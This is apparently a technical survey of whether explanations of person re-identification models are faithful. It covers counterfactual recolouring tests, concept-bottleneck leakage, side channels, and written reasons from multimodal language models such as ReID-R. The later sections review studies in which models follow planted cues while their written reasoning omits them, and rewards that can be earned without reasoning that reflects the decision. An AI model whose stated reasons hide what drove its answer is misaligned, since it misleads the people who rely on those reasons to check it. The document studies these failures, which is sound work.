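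The size of the two edits needs to be defined without using the model under test, for example simply as the average change per pixel. If the jacket fills 30% of the crop and its pixels change by 40 units, the average over the crop is 12, so the lighting edit should change every pixel by 12. It should change only the brightness, because a warmer or cooler light would also recolour the jacket. A closer control would recolour an equally large area that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the trousers.

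The last two rows test whether the jacket and the wall are redundant cues. With a new wall, the blue jacket lowers the similarity by 0.02, about as much as before, so the wall was not masking a strong dependence on colour. If the value in the last row had been 0.45, the verdict would have been different, and a fair explanation would have mentioned both the jacket and the wall.

Changing the wall has by far the largest effect, and it is the only single change that moves the image out of first place. The explanation "both wear a red jacket" is true of the two pictures, but it is a poor account of why the model matched them.

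If another model's similarity fell to 0.51 with one blue jacket, the tester should then recolour both jackets the same blue. If the similarity returns to about 0.80, the model was responding to the jackets' matching colours, as the word "both" implies. If it stays near 0.51, the model may have been responding to something about red itself, or to damage from the editing.

### From one pair to many

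A single pair can mislead, because one edit may go wrong or one wall may be unusual. For each pair i, let

dᵢ = Δᵢ(named attribute) − Δᵢ(control edit)

For the office pair, this is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. If the same editor makes both edits, its side effects largely cancel. Over many pairs, a faithful method should give values of dᵢ clearly above zero.

When Roberts and colleagues removed the concepts that two images shared, the cosine similarity fell in 91% to 95% of pairs. Most edits to a well-matched pair lower the similarity, so without a control edit, such a count can't distinguish an important attribute from an unimportant one.

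People who appear in many images can also dominate the average. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, who had between 13 and 183 training images per jaguar, averaged their accuracy scores within each animal before averaging across animals. Suppose one person contributes 100 pairs with a mean d of 0.01, and two others contribute 10 pairs each, with means of 0.05 and 0.06. The average over all pairs is 0.0175, but the average over people is 0.04. Margins of error should come from resampling people rather than pairs, because pairs showing the same person in the same jacket are not independent.

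Even when the average is positive, an explanation can be right about the model but uninformative about the pair, as SANE's prior showed. One way to test for this is to collect matches in which both people wear red jackets and split them by what the explanation names. If recolouring lowers the similarity by 0.060 where the method named the jacket and by 0.055 where it named something else (these figures are also invented), the explanations reflect that jackets matter to this model but barely distinguish the matches in which they matter more. Any method that explains individual matches should also beat a rule that names the same attribute every time.

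### Models with a known cue

If an explanation of an ordinary model disagrees with the result of an edit, either could be wrong, because no one knows which attributes the model actually relies on. Testers can address this by planting a cue for the model to rely on, which gives them a known answer to check both against.

The simplest version of this test converts every image to grey before it enters the network, in both training and use. The model then can't respond to hue, so an explanation such as "because both jackets are red" must be wrong. A method that still names colours is describing the pictures, not how the model matched them. This control is stricter than using CASE-Net, which receives colour images and whose Rank-1 accuracy fell by 13 points when both query and gallery images were turned grey.

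Planting a presence takes two models. The first is trained on images recoloured so that each person always wears a jacket in their own distinctive colour. The second is trained on images in which each person's jacket colour changes every time, so colour is useless for telling people apart. *Training-free Clothing Region of Interest Self-correction for Virtual Try-On* has already made images similar to the second set for retraining SCNet. Both sets show the same people, poses and backgrounds, with equally artificial jackets.

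Training doesn't guarantee that a model picks up the intended cue, so the tester has to check by recolouring jackets in new images. The similarity score should fall sharply for the model trained with fixed jacket colours and barely change for the other. The tester then runs the explanation method on the same test pairs with each model. Because the images are identical, any difference in the explanations must come from the models. If the method names jacket colour for 90% of matches by the model that uses it and 85% of matches by the model that doesn't, its explanations mostly reflect what people are wearing.

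A graded version would fix the jacket colours for 25%, 50% or 75% of the people in training. The measured effect of recolouring should rise with that share, and so should the weight a faithful explanation gives to the jacket. SANE would also fail the coloured-square test suggested earlier for AMD, because it always has to name an attribute of the query.

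## Are models built around attributes or body parts faithful by design?

SANE and AMD explain a model that has already been trained, so their explanations can disagree with what the model computed. A developer could instead build a model that calculates the match score from named attributes or body parts, and show the user the numbers used to calculate the score.

### A score made of attributes

The standard design is the concept bottleneck, which Debot and Marra (2025) describe in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* as two functions in a row. First, a neural network turns an image into scores for properties people can name, such as "whiskers" and "tail". Then a second function, often a weighted sum, computes an answer, such as "cat", from those scores alone.

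For re-ID, the first function could give each image x a score cₖ(x) between 0 and 1 for every attribute k. The second would compare two images:

s(q, g) = Σₖ wₖ (1 − |cₖ(q) − cₖ(g)|)

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and stay fixed after training. With three attributes and invented numbers, the office pair might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight | Query | Gallery image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
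| Red jacket | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Backpack | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Long hair | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The jacket contributes 0.60 of the 0.96 match score. The backpack contributes 0.27 because neither person seems to have one. These contributions are exact because the model adds them up to get its score. Lowering the gallery image's jacket score to 0.1 reduces the match score by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. AMD's percentages are not guaranteed to be exact.

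### What the "red jacket" unit responds to

Only the addition is guaranteed to be exact. The "red jacket" score is the output of a neural network, and it gets its name from the labels used in training. If the people in red jackets mostly walked under warm lamps in the training images, the network may have learned to respond to the lamps. Both office images would then score 0.9 because of the lighting, and the table would look the same.

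Per-person labels like those of Lin and colleagues make this more likely. When a labelled backpack is not visible in an image, training rewards the "backpack" unit for predicting it from something else, such as the person's face or shoes.

Margeloiu and colleagues found evidence of this problem in 2021. Using saliency maps of concept bottlenecks, they showed that a unit can predict its concept accurately without relying only on features specific to that concept, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

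Restricting a unit to one part of the body doesn't necessarily make a model's explanations faithful. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) divided photographs of birds and faces into parts, averaged a frozen model's features over each part, and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from these averages. If features were local, the wing's features should predict wing colour much better than the head's. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the correct part's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher by only 0.025 on birds and 0.040 on faces.

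Some of this overlap could be real, since a bird's head and wing often have similar colours. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with early masking, which stops the model from exchanging information between parts at any layer. The correct part's advantage rose to 0.062 on birds and 0.272 on faces. So much of the overlap came from the model mixing the parts together, and a score can also depend on the head even when its heat map highlights only the wing.

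### Leakage

Attribute scores leak when they carry information about the final answer that the true attribute values don't contain. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues that demonstrated this. A model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". True yes/no values identify the 3s and 4s but don't distinguish between the other eight digits. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy with these values is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

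A neural network, however, outputs soft scores. For "is a 3", it might give an image of a 7 a score of 0.03 and an image of a 0 a score of 0.001, and the second function can learn to use such differences to tell odd from even. Margeloiu and colleagues had found leakage in models that learn both functions together. Mahinpei and colleagues found it even in models that learn the concepts first, without training the concept scores to help with the final task.

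Suppose the "red jacket" unit always gives one person 0.91 and another 0.97. Both wear red jackets, so the unit classifies the attribute correctly. But when the first person is the query, their own images get 0.60 from the jacket, while the other person's get 0.6 × 0.94 ≈ 0.56. The model has told them apart by the unit's exact value, even though the label "red jacket" describes both equally well.

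Soft attribute scores have ample capacity to leak information about identity. In a training set of 751 equally common people, a yes/no label can hold at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about who someone is, while a soft score could in principle hold ln 751 ≈ 6.6 nats. Training on identities also strongly encourages leakage, because it rewards any unit that can separate people. If five members of staff share every listed attribute, a bottleneck without leakage gives them equal scores and ranks the right one first only one time in five.

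Researchers have proposed several ways to detect leakage:

- **Comparing accuracy.** *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that the true concept values allow. It adds that when a model leaks, correcting its concepts by hand can lower its accuracy, because the correction overwrites the extra information.
- **Restricting the concepts.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer and checks whether the learned scores predict it better than the true values do. In its example, a model recognises men by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".
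- **Shuffling the concepts.** If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, shuffling the concepts should reduce accuracy to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a model that learns its concepts without hand-made labels, and no sign of it in its own model.
- **Estimating information.** Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, and its stability depended on the choice of classifier.

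A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a model's predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, and a model called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

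One remedy is to train the second function on true attribute values, so that it never learns to exploit small differences between soft scores. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that models trained this way lose more accuracy than others when the list of concepts is incomplete.

Another approach is to restrict which part of the image each unit can use. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* confines each concept to its own body part. Aniraj and colleagues built early masking into a model, which roughly doubled the computation, and found that the mask has to be strict. On chest X-rays, the part that best predicted a disease overlapped with the diseased area in 76% of cases when the mask blocked everything else, but in only 28% when it let a little through. For re-ID, strict masks would stop the shoes from influencing the jacket unit, though that unit could still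 use a logo on the jacket.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. A model with some leakage can still respond well when an expert corrects its concepts. On this view, leakage doesn't make the explanations worse, because a model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage.

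That last step seems wrong for explanations of a match. A strict bottleneck with a short list of attributes makes more mistakes, but its attribute scores account for the whole match score, even when the match is wrong. In a leaky model, part of the score shown next to "red jacket" reflects something else, and the operator can't tell how much. A leaky model may still be better for finding people, as long as nobody presents its attribute scores as the reasons for a match.

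### Side channels

Many developers accept that the attribute list is incomplete and give the model a second route to the answer, called a side channel. In re-ID, this is usually an ordinary embedding whose similarity is added to the attribute or part scores. *Identity-Guided Human Semantic Parsing for Person Re-Identification* (2020) already used this idea. Its distance between two images always includes terms for the whole image and the whole foreground, plus a term for each body part visible in both images.

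If a model has a side channel that lets it match people using information other than the attributes, the attributes may contribute very little. *In PRAISE of Attributes* compared images by how well each fitted a list of phrases, such as "a photo of a person wearing a red shirt". This similarity was close to its maximum whether or not two images showed the same person. Adding it to the ordinary score with a weight of 0.1 raised mAP on Market-1501 from 35.0% to 39.2% but lowered Rank-1 from 62.6% to 60.3%.

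The finished PRAISE method uses the phrases to select directions in the embedding and adapts the model to each batch of queries, which brings mAP to 46.5% and Rank-1 to 71.1%. When the researchers replaced the phrase directions with unnamed principal components of the gallery's embeddings, mAP was still 45.2% but Rank-1 was only 62.9%. The attributes therefore improved Rank-1 but made little difference to mAP, so a gain from an "attribute" component doesn't by itself show that the named attributes caused it.

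Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image. The share of predictions that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score. For re-ID, one could give every gallery image the same embedding similarity and count the queries whose top result doesn't change. With 1,000 queries, the inequality they use gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, although they give 2 points in their worked example.

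Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts contain all the information needed. Penalising the model during training whenever the side channel changed its prediction raised the score considerably. On photographs of celebrities, the penalty barely reduced one linear model's best accuracy, from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the model's largest weights moved from unnamed features to concepts such as "gray hair".

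On the digit task, linear models could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a weighted sum of the concepts can't express the task. Similarly, the re-ID formula above can't express a rule such as "compare backpacks only if both people are seen from behind", so a model that needs the rule will learn it through the side channel.

A second measure shows how much each part of the score affects the ranking. For one query, let a be the attribute part of each gallery image's score and e the embedding part. The attributes' share of the variation is

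Cov(a, a + e) / Var(a + e)

and the embedding's share is the rest. The average size of the two parts would be a poor guide. If the embedding adds between 0.80 and 0.82 to every candidate and the attributes add between 0.10 and 0.50, the embedding supplies most of each score, but the attributes determine almost the entire order. Leakage affects this measure as well, since anything that the attribute scores have absorbed counts in their favour.

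### PLOT, DiCo and InterPartAbility

Three recent systems, all presented as interpretable, search for people using a written description instead of a query image. They are *PLOT* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), DiCo (Kim and Eom, 2026, *Disentangled Concept Representation for Text-to-image Person Re-identification*) and *InterPartAbility* (Murtaza, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). The accuracy figures are for CUHK-PEDES, a benchmark of 40,206 images with descriptions.

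| | PLOT | DiCo | InterPartAbility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score compares | whole image and 8 parts | whole image, 8 parts and 8 "concept blocks" per part | parts, matched to phrases |
| What the user can see | attention maps and part weights | attention maps for parts and blocks | a map of the image region for each phrase |
| How the authors tested interpretability | example pictures | example pictures and plots of the embeddings | masking tests |
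| Intervention | none | none | masks the highlighted regions |
| Rank-1 (%) | 75.28 | 77.21 | 78.17 |

PLOT turns both the text and the image into eight part vectors, called slots, which compete for words and image patches. Nobody labels the parts, but the fourth slot, for example, usually settles on footwear. The final score is

s = cos(whole text, whole image) + Σₖ aₖ cos(text part k, image part k)

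The first term is a side channel, which can affect the score without going through the parts. The weights aₖ add up to 1, and PLOT computes them from the text alone, so they are the same for every image in the gallery. They show which parts the description emphasises, but they can't explain why one image ranks above another. The products aₖ × cos(text part k, image part k) would give each part's exact contribution to the score, but Park and colleagues display only the weights and the attention maps.

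They also report that when no shoes are visible, the footwear slot attends to something irrelevant. The slot's weight is low if the description doesn't mention shoes either. But if the description does mention them, the weight stays high even when the camera has cut off the person's feet, and the irrelevant region counts as evidence about shoes.

DiCo divides each slot into eight blocks, meant to separate properties such as colour and texture. Its score adds the similarities of the whole image, the slots and the blocks, each with a weight of 1. Kim and Eom also train every slot to identify the person on its own, which raised Rank-1 accuracy from 75.25% to 76.89%. This training directly encourages leakage, because it rewards the footwear slot for encoding any clue to the person's identity, even one unrelated to footwear.

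Kim and Eom plot the block vectors of many images and find a separate cluster for each block, which they present as evidence that the blocks represent different concepts. But DiCo builds each block's vector by averaging entries from that block's own dictionary. Vectors from different dictionaries would probably form separate clusters even if none of them had a meaning people could name. Examples in which one block attends to colour words and another to clothing words are more informative, but they are only examples. Kim and Eom acknowledge that the slots sometimes respond to the background and that the blocks aren't fully separated.

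PLOT and DiCo both apply their slots to the final features of a CLIP model. Aniraj and colleagues found a lot of mixing between parts in this arrangement. Fine-tuning may have reduced the mixing, but training on identities puts little pressure on the models to keep the parts separate.

The part comparisons improve accuracy. Rank-1 is 72.65% for a version of PLOT without them and 69.26% for a version of DiCo trained only to match whole images and texts. But these versions were trained separately, so the gains don't measure how much the parts contribute to the finished models' scores. Neither paper reports results after removing the whole-image term from the finished model and ranking the gallery again, so it is unknown how much accuracy either system would lose by relying on parts alone.

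Murtaza and colleagues criticise slot-based methods for failing to tie image regions reliably to meaningful concepts and for offering only pictures as evidence. Their system trains a standard text-to-image model with short phrases about parts of the person and pushes its attention towards the region each phrase describes. If the score still combines a whole-image similarity with the part matches, the system has the same side channel as PLOT and DiCo, and the phrase maps explain only part of each match.

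Its evaluation is an advance because it includes an intervention: it masks the regions that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the search becomes. On RSTPReid, another benchmark with descriptions, Murtaza and colleagues report a change in Rank-1 of 10.87%. To interpret this figure, we need to know how much Rank-1 changes when random regions of the same size are masked. Like other masking tests, this one can support the claim that the jacket region mattered, but not the claim that the word "red" did.

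Such models may also match full descriptions well but be unreliable on a single phrase such as "red jacket". In *Composite-Attribute Person Re-Identification via Pose-Guided Disentanglement*, Patwari, Vesdapunt and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search with an image and a text together. Rank-1 accuracy fell by half when the text was a few keywords instead of detailed sentences. They blame ambiguity, training biases and attributes that are rare in the data.

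### Recolouring the jacket in a model with named units

Models with named units do have one clear advantage, which is that recolouring tests reveal more about them. In an ordinary model, the tester sees only whether the match score moves. In a concept bottleneck, the tester also sees which unit moved. Suppose the "red jacket" score of the office image behaves as follows (the numbers are again invented):

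| Edit to the gallery image | "Red jacket" score, sound unit | "Red jacket" score, mislabelled unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Jacket recoloured blue | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wall and lighting replaced | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Before the edits, both units give the same score and explanation. The second unit responds mostly to the corridor, so the model adds up its contributions correctly but mislabels the largest one. The same test can detect leakage between attributes, because recolouring the jacket shouldn't change the scores for "backpack" or "long hair". For PLOT and DiCo, the tester could also check whether a blue jacket changes the footwear slot.

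## Do written reasons from multimodal language models describe the match?

With PLOT and DiCo, the operator has to interpret maps and weights. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in words, can write a reason such as "both wear a red jacket" and then give a verdict. *MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such models directly on ten kinds of re-ID task and reported good results.

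Unlike the explanations from AMD and SANE, these written reasons can affect the verdict, because the same network generates the reason first and then the verdict. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do in re-ID.

### Five candidates from the whole gallery

The clearest example is ReID-R, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present in *Thinking Before Matching*. It works in four steps:

1. A separate vision transformer, an ordinary re-ID model, ranks the gallery by comparing embeddings.
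2. The five nearest images go to the language model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training.
3. The language model looks at the query with one candidate at a time, describes and compares the two people, and answers yes or no.
4. The software moves the candidates that got a "yes" ahead of those that got a "no".

Suppose the vision transformer ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, E, and the language model answers "yes" only for B and D. If candidates with the same answer keep their original order, as the paper implies, the final order is B, D, A, C, E. The written reasons can explain why B overtook A, but not why B is ahead of D, because the embeddings alone determined the order of those two.

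The reasons also can't explain why anyone else was excluded. If the right person ranked sixth, the language model never received that image and wrote nothing about it. In the office example, the vision transformer might select five people mainly because they stand in front of pale walls. The language model could then accept the one in a red jacket and give the jacket as its reason, although the walls largely determined which people it considered.

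### What earns a reward

Zhang and colleagues trained the language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. This method needs identity labels but no reasoning written by people.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees a query with several gallery images, describes each image and picks out the same person. In the second, it judges one pair at a time, as it will in use. The reward in the second stage is

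R = R_format + R_acc + R_c if the verdict is right, and R = R_format if it is wrong.

R_format is for the required layout and R_acc is 1 for a correct verdict. R_c measures how well the descriptions fit the images:

R_c = ½ [sim(T_q, I_q) + sim(T_c, I_c)]

T_q and T_c are the written descriptions of the query and the candidate, and I_q and I_c are their images. SigLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a shared embedding space, computes the similarity.

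Every term in the reward depends only on the images, the text and the verdict. Two models that describe the two red jackets correctly in the same words and answer "yes" therefore get the same reward, even if one answered because of the jackets and the other because of the walls. The formula also doesn't score the sentence that connects the descriptions to the verdict, so a response can get the full reward even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its descriptions.

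Once the model usually gets a pair right, description quality dominates training. The method adjusts each reward by subtracting the mean of its group of eight responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all eight verdicts are right, and the description reward R_c is 0.10 for four responses and 0.14 for the others, the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. They are also −1 and +1 if four verdicts are wrong and four are right, with equally good descriptions. A small improvement in wording can therefore count as much as the difference between a wrong and a right verdict.

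The first stage uses a contrastive version of R_c, which includes this term for the query's description:

R_q = sim(T_q, I_q) + sim(T_q, I_pos) − 2 sim(T_q, I_neg)

The term rewards a description that fits the query and another image of the same person but not an image of a stranger. Suppose "a person in a red jacket" has a similarity of 0.12 to each image of the person and 0.10 to the image of the stranger, who also wears red. The term then equals 0.04. If "a person in a pale corridor" has similarities of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05 to the same images, the term equals 0.12. The formula therefore allows the corridor to count as evidence of identity, although the corridor will help less often when the two images of the person come from different cameras.

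The rewards encourage useful reasoning to some extent. Descriptions are rewarded only if the verdict is right, and training makes text that helps the model reach the right verdict more likely. But the rewards don't guarantee useful reasoning, because the model can also earn them in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained on random pairs, 99.83% of which showed different people, the model learned to answer "no" every time and stopped writing reasons.

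### The missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested several language models in the same pipeline. "Hard pairs" are pairs selected from among the vision transformer's top results.

| Language model | Market-1501, mAP (%) | Market-1501, Rank-1 (%) | CUHK03, mAP (%) | CUHK03, Rank-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no re-ID training | 91.4 | 94.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no re-ID training | 92.4 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
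| Qwen, first stage only, hard pairs | 92.4 | 96.2 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen, second stage only, hard pairs | 92.2 | 95.9 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen, both stages, hard pairs (ReID-R) | 92.5 | 96.5 | 85.6 | 87.7 |

The full training adds 0.1 points of mAP on Market-1501 and 1.6 on CUHK03. Neither stage alone improves on the untrained model on any measure.

The paper gives no result for the vision transformer alone, so we can't tell how much of the 92.4% comes from the language model. The failed run on random pairs could have provided that result, because the vision transformer's ranking stays unchanged if the language model answers "no" to all five candidates. But the paper's table lists that run only as "mode collapse", without accuracy figures.

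The other rows are hard to interpret for the same reason. A language model that almost always gives the same answer will score close to the vision transformer, however poor its reasons are. Gemini's lower score on CUHK03 could mean that it changed the order more often and made more mistakes when it did.

*Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (Li and Gong, 2026) does report results with and without a language model. Its system, MUSE, sends the top 40 candidates to a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers yes or no without giving reasons. MUSE then combines the probability of "no" with the original distance. On datasets that the retrieval model had trained on, this raised mAP from 87.5% to 89.4% on Market-1501, from 69.7% to 70.6% on MSMT17, and from 69.0% to 82.3% on CUHK03. A trained language model can therefore improve matching a lot, at least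 where the retrieval model is weak.

Li and Gong also tried Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model ReID-R starts from, without ReID-R's training, and it added almost nothing to a standard re-ranking method. In two tests on unfamiliar datasets, mAP rose from 51.8% to 51.9% and from 34.5% to 34.8%. If the untrained model is about as useful in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, nearly all of the pipeline's 92.4% comes from the vision transformer. This is only a guess, because MUSE gives the language model's answer a weight of 0.2, whereas in ReID-R a "yes" overrides the original order.

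MUSE also shows that a language model can improve matching without being told which attributes to use. Its prompt lists hair, clothing, bags and similar cues to use, and forbids using background, pose and camera angle. With the prompt, mAP rose by 5.0 points in one test and 3.0 in the other. In a version trained and tested without it, mAP rose by 4.5 and 2.1 points, so the model probably learned most of the improvement from labelled pairs of images. Li and Gong didn't test whether the prompt stopped the model from using the background.

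### The case for "verifiable" reasons

Zhang and colleagues write that ReID-R's decisions are "grounded in verifiable, logical justifications". Their evidence is a small set of selected examples. In one, two people wear similar shirts and trousers, and the model rejects the match because it describes one as female and the other as male. In another, it accepts a blurred pair because both people carry a prominent bag. In the other two main examples, it accepts matches based on similar clothes and a similar outline.

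The examples show that ReID-R can write sensible comparisons, but not how often its descriptions are right or whether its verdict would have changed without the bag. The paper says the model relies on lasting cues such as posture instead of clothing colour, but three of its four main examples cite clothes or a bag, and Li and Gong's prompt treats pose as something to ignore. When people change clothes on PRCC, ReID-R's Rank-1 accuracy is 46.4%, almost the same as the 46.3% that Zhang and colleagues list for IANet, a 2019 re-ID model that gives no written reasons.

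The accuracy results also cast doubt on whether the written reasons describe the match. Zhang and colleagues call the untrained Qwen model's evidence poor, and they quote a response from the version trained only in the second stage that describes the person's posture as both impossible to make out and consistent with the query's. Yet both models' mAP on Market-1501 is within 0.3 points of ReID-R's. Either the vision transformer supplies nearly all the accuracy, or the verdicts don't depend much on how good the reasons are.

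An operator can verify that both people carry a bag, but, as in the office example, this doesn't establish whether the model used that detail to match them. People can also miss errors when they check a description against a picture. In an example from *More Powerful, Less Verifiable* (2026), everyone rejected a false claim that an image contained a toy gun, but only 40% rejected a claim that a child's pacifier was a blue candy. Calling a navy jacket black is like the pacifier error because it misdescribes something that is in the image, and written comparisons of blurred images probably contain many such mistakes.

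### Written reasons for face matches

Work on face recognition shows more clearly how an explanation can fail to describe the way a decision was made. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain the judgements of AdaFace, a separate face recognition model. GPT-4o cited sensible features, such as eyebrow shape and the jawline, and corrected some of AdaFace's errors. When GPT-4o disagrees with AdaFace, its text can't describe how AdaFace reached its verdict, though it may be useful as a second opinion.

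*VerLM* (2026) trains one model to compare two faces and explain the result. A language model wrote the training explanations from image captions, and people then checked them. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a generator that learns to produce reasons people accept. The checkers can remove false descriptions, but they can't know what the trained model will use to compare faces.

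*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a case in which all the tested models gave two different people a high similarity score. The models' explanations offered a plausible rationale for the score but did not establish that the faces belonged to the same person. A model can therefore give a consistent explanation for a confident false match.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

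The most direct test of written reasoning is to edit it and let the model continue. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. In one experiment they inserted mistakes into the text. In another they left the text alone but replaced the zoomed-in crops with ones from the wrong part of the image.

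Mistakes in the text reduced accuracy much more than wrong crops did. The answers therefore depended on the words, which gives some support to the written reasoning. But the text also presented the crops as evidence, even though they had little effect on the answers. Liu and colleagues blame training that rewarded the models for including crops, whether or not the crops were relevant. ReID-R's reward checks the descriptions against the images, but it doesn't test whether the verdict depends on those descriptions.

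A change in the answer after an edit can also be misleading. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading hints about 50 recoloured photographs and then replaced its reasoning.

| Text supplied before the final answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Its own reasoning, written with the hints | 3 |
| Its reasoning from a run without hints | 30 |
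| Only the answer from the run without hints | 38 |
| Reasoning from the run without hints, with the answer removed | 1 |

The better reasoning raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 30, but stating the answer alone worked better still, and the reasoning barely helped once the answer was removed. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that the remaining text was mostly generic, so more informative reasoning might have helped. When testing ReID-R, anyone who edits "both jackets are red" must therefore also remove any phrase such as "so this is probably the same person". Otherwise the model may only be repeating that verdict.

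### Cues that the text leaves out

A second kind of test adds a cue that pushes the model towards an answer and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two marked objects was closer to the camera, and added cues to the text, such as "the answer is A", or to the image, such as a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, the models mentioned text cues more often than image cues, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box.

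Another test by Balasubramanian and colleagues uses hair colour and gender, two attributes that also appear in re-ID. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is more common among women, and gender affected the models' judgements of hair colour. Many of the explanations mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason for the judgement. By contrast, when models used the landscape to decide whether a bird was a water bird, their explanations often gave it as a reason. The researchers suggest that models' explanations include the cues that seem reasonable to rely on and omit the others.

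If they are right, a prompt like Li and Gong's could make explanations less faithful. It forbids using the background, which makes the background unreasonable to cite but doesn't remove it from the image. A model that still uses the wall to match people would then be especially likely to write about the jacket instead.

In the same study, models trained with reinforcement learning to reason disclosed planted cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. ReID-R also uses reinforcement learning, but with different rewards and on a single task, so it may not share this advantage.

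A model can mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 scenes in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the colour of a shape correctly, and added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong answer. The model followed the marks in 44 scenes and mentioned no cue in 40 of those. When a misleading text hint was added as well, it gave the wrong answer in 49 scenes but mentioned no cue in only 6. Most of the explanations mentioned the text hint, but only 8 of the 49 mentioned the marks, so an explanation can disclose one influence and omit another.

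Whether newer models follow planted cues depends on the task. GPT-6 Luna followed none of the cues on 48 recoloured photographs. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, it followed them in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. The second result is more worrying for re-ID, because comparing two people is closer to judging visual similarity than to naming a colour.

Models can also break rules they have stated. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of a drawing had to be coloured before they would call the object by that colour. They then showed the models drawings with different amounts of colour. For objects with a typical colour, such as apples, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. People largely kept to their rules, apart from overestimating how much of the drawing was coloured. Larger models did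 better, and all models did better on plain shapes, which have no typical colour. Most jackets, like plain shapes, have no typical colour, though some uniforms do.

### Changing what the text cites

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds the visual evidence a model cites in its explanation, edits that evidence in the image and asks the question again. In one example, a model identified a tennis racket by its strings. When the software replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

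A model passes an edit only if both its answer and its explanation fit the edited image. The answer can stay the same. A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen, so "a car" remains a good answer as long as the new explanation no longer cites the headlights. On 300 questions, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. When two human judges agreed on a case, the automatic score matched them 94% of the time.

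Failing the test is good evidence that something is wrong with the explanation, but passing is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a re-ID model uses the wall to match the office pair. After one jacket turns blue, it writes "the jackets differ, but the build is the same" and still answers "yes". Both the answer and the explanation fit the new picture, so the model passes without mentioning the wall.

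### Training for better reasons

Several methods make written reasoning more accurate. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) has a model rewrite any reasoning step that doesn't fit the image. The model fixed over 90% of the faulty steps within three attempts, and its final answers also became more accurate. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) improved what they call perceptual faithfulness by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

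Both papers use "faithful" to mean that the text matches the image, not the model's computation. Still, the accuracy gain in *Journey Before Destination* is some evidence that written reasons reflect the computation. If correcting the descriptions improves the answers, the answers probably depend on them, unless the extra attempts helped in some other way.

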